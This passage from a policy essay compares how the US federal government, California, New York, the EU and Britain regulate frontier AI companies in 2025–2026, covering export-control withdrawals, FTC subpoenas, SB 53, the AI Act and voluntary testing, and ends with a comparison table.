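Johansen and Kruck expect hard regulation as long as both pressures stay strong, though they doubt it will last, because every mode leaves policymakers dissatisfied. Neither pressure has eased, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the order under which the Biden administration had required developers to report on their largest models. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell one of its more advanced chips to approved customers in China if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Both decisions loosened rules from the hard phase and followed a change of president, which fits the party-politics explanation that Johansen and Kruck rejected.

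In 2026 the government became much more forceful. Hegseth put an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts and punished Anthropic for refusing it. These orders and sanctions fit the hierarchical half of hard regulation, but the regulatory half was mostly missing. Hard regulation in their sense consists of precise obligations that companies can read in advance, whereas the government imposed its harshest measures case by case. Their scheme has no category for a state that coerces companies without telling them the rules, which is close to how the United States has treated frontier AI companies since June 2026.

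Johansen and Kruck's theory covers weapons, not the general-purpose models most people use, so a poor fit with those models would not refute it. A more serious concern is that dissatisfaction can explain a change in any direction. Unless they can say how soon dissatisfaction should produce a reform, almost any sequence of events could be consistent with the theory.

### American federal power over AI companies

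The executive order of June 2026, which called for voluntary testing before release, leaves companies the most autonomy. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not allow them back until July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

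A formal license would give companies more protection than this arrangement. The law would state what an applicant must show, and a company could challenge a refusal. Export controls offer much less protection, because the 2018 statute behind them exempts them from the ordinary law under which courts review agencies. A company can still argue that the government has violated the Constitution. A request like the one to OpenAI gives a company nothing to challenge, and refusing is hard when the government can withdraw the company's models.

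The government also keeps the terms of testing secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose how the framework works. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a dangerous flaw would help attackers. But the government could publish its standards and procedures without publishing test results.

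None of this required allegiance, but as with the unexplained dismissals of officers, those affected could not see the standard being applied. A company in that position has to guess what would satisfy officials, and political friendliness is one of the easier things to try. The exclusion of Anthropic from federal work made it more plausible that friendliness would help.

In another order, issued in July 2025, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers would have to be neutral under objective control, and the rule applies to every bidder. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that models should not favor. A later administration could keep the neutrality requirement and substitute its own example, and developers would then have to retrain models after elections. For the standard to be neutral,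 someone other than the incumbent would have to judge whether models meet it.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the same companies under a much older law, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

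This law could give some force to voluntary promises, because a company that publishes a safety policy and secretly ignores it may be deceiving its customers and could face a penalty. The procedure also has a safeguard, since the commission must ask a federal court to enforce a demand that a company resists. The weakness is who decides which companies to investigate. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, and Anthropic was already fighting his administration in court when the demands arrived. OpenAI's subpoena is some evidence against retaliation, but a commission with members from both parties would have been more credible.

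### State, European and British rules

California and New York rely on enforceable rules that leave the engineering to the companies. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

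A company under SB 53 writes its own standards and must then follow them, much as a profession does, with a court to settle disputes, but the standards it writes could be weak. The law also defines catastrophic risk by deaths and property damage from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so it probably wouldn't cover a chief executive who quietly used an obedient model to gain political power. Federal politics may limit these laws as well, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

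The European Union has the fullest set of public rules. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, lower or raise a fine.

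Companies also have some choice about how to comply. One accepted way is to follow a code of practice drafted by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined in July 2025 and has to show compliance by other means. This is fairly close to the bargain of autonomy under outside standards, except that the EU does not require political neutrality. The Commission both shapes and enforces the rules. A government that wanted to use them against a company it disliked would have to work through 27 member states and a court.

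Britain still relies on developers' consent for its AI Security Institute to test new models. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI that would cover disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until a bill passes, a developer could stop cooperating with the institute without breaking the law.

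| Measure | What it rests on | Public? | Reviewable by courts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing before release | Company consent | The order is, the testing terms are not | Little to review, since taking part is voluntary |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Discretionary state power | The action became known, without a clear standard for the next case | Narrowly |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | An informal request | Partly | No |
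| Federal Trade Commission demands | General consumer law | The law is, investigations mostly are not | Yes |
| California and New York laws | Enforceable rules, with company-written safety plans | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable rules | Yes, though much company documentation is confidential | Yes |
| British testing | Company consent | Partly | No binding rule yet |

The public and reviewable rules do not cover military use. The AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, and California and New York cannot regulate how the Pentagon fights. For the uses Anthropic and Hegseth argued about, the main written limits specific to a model are still those in the supplier's contract.
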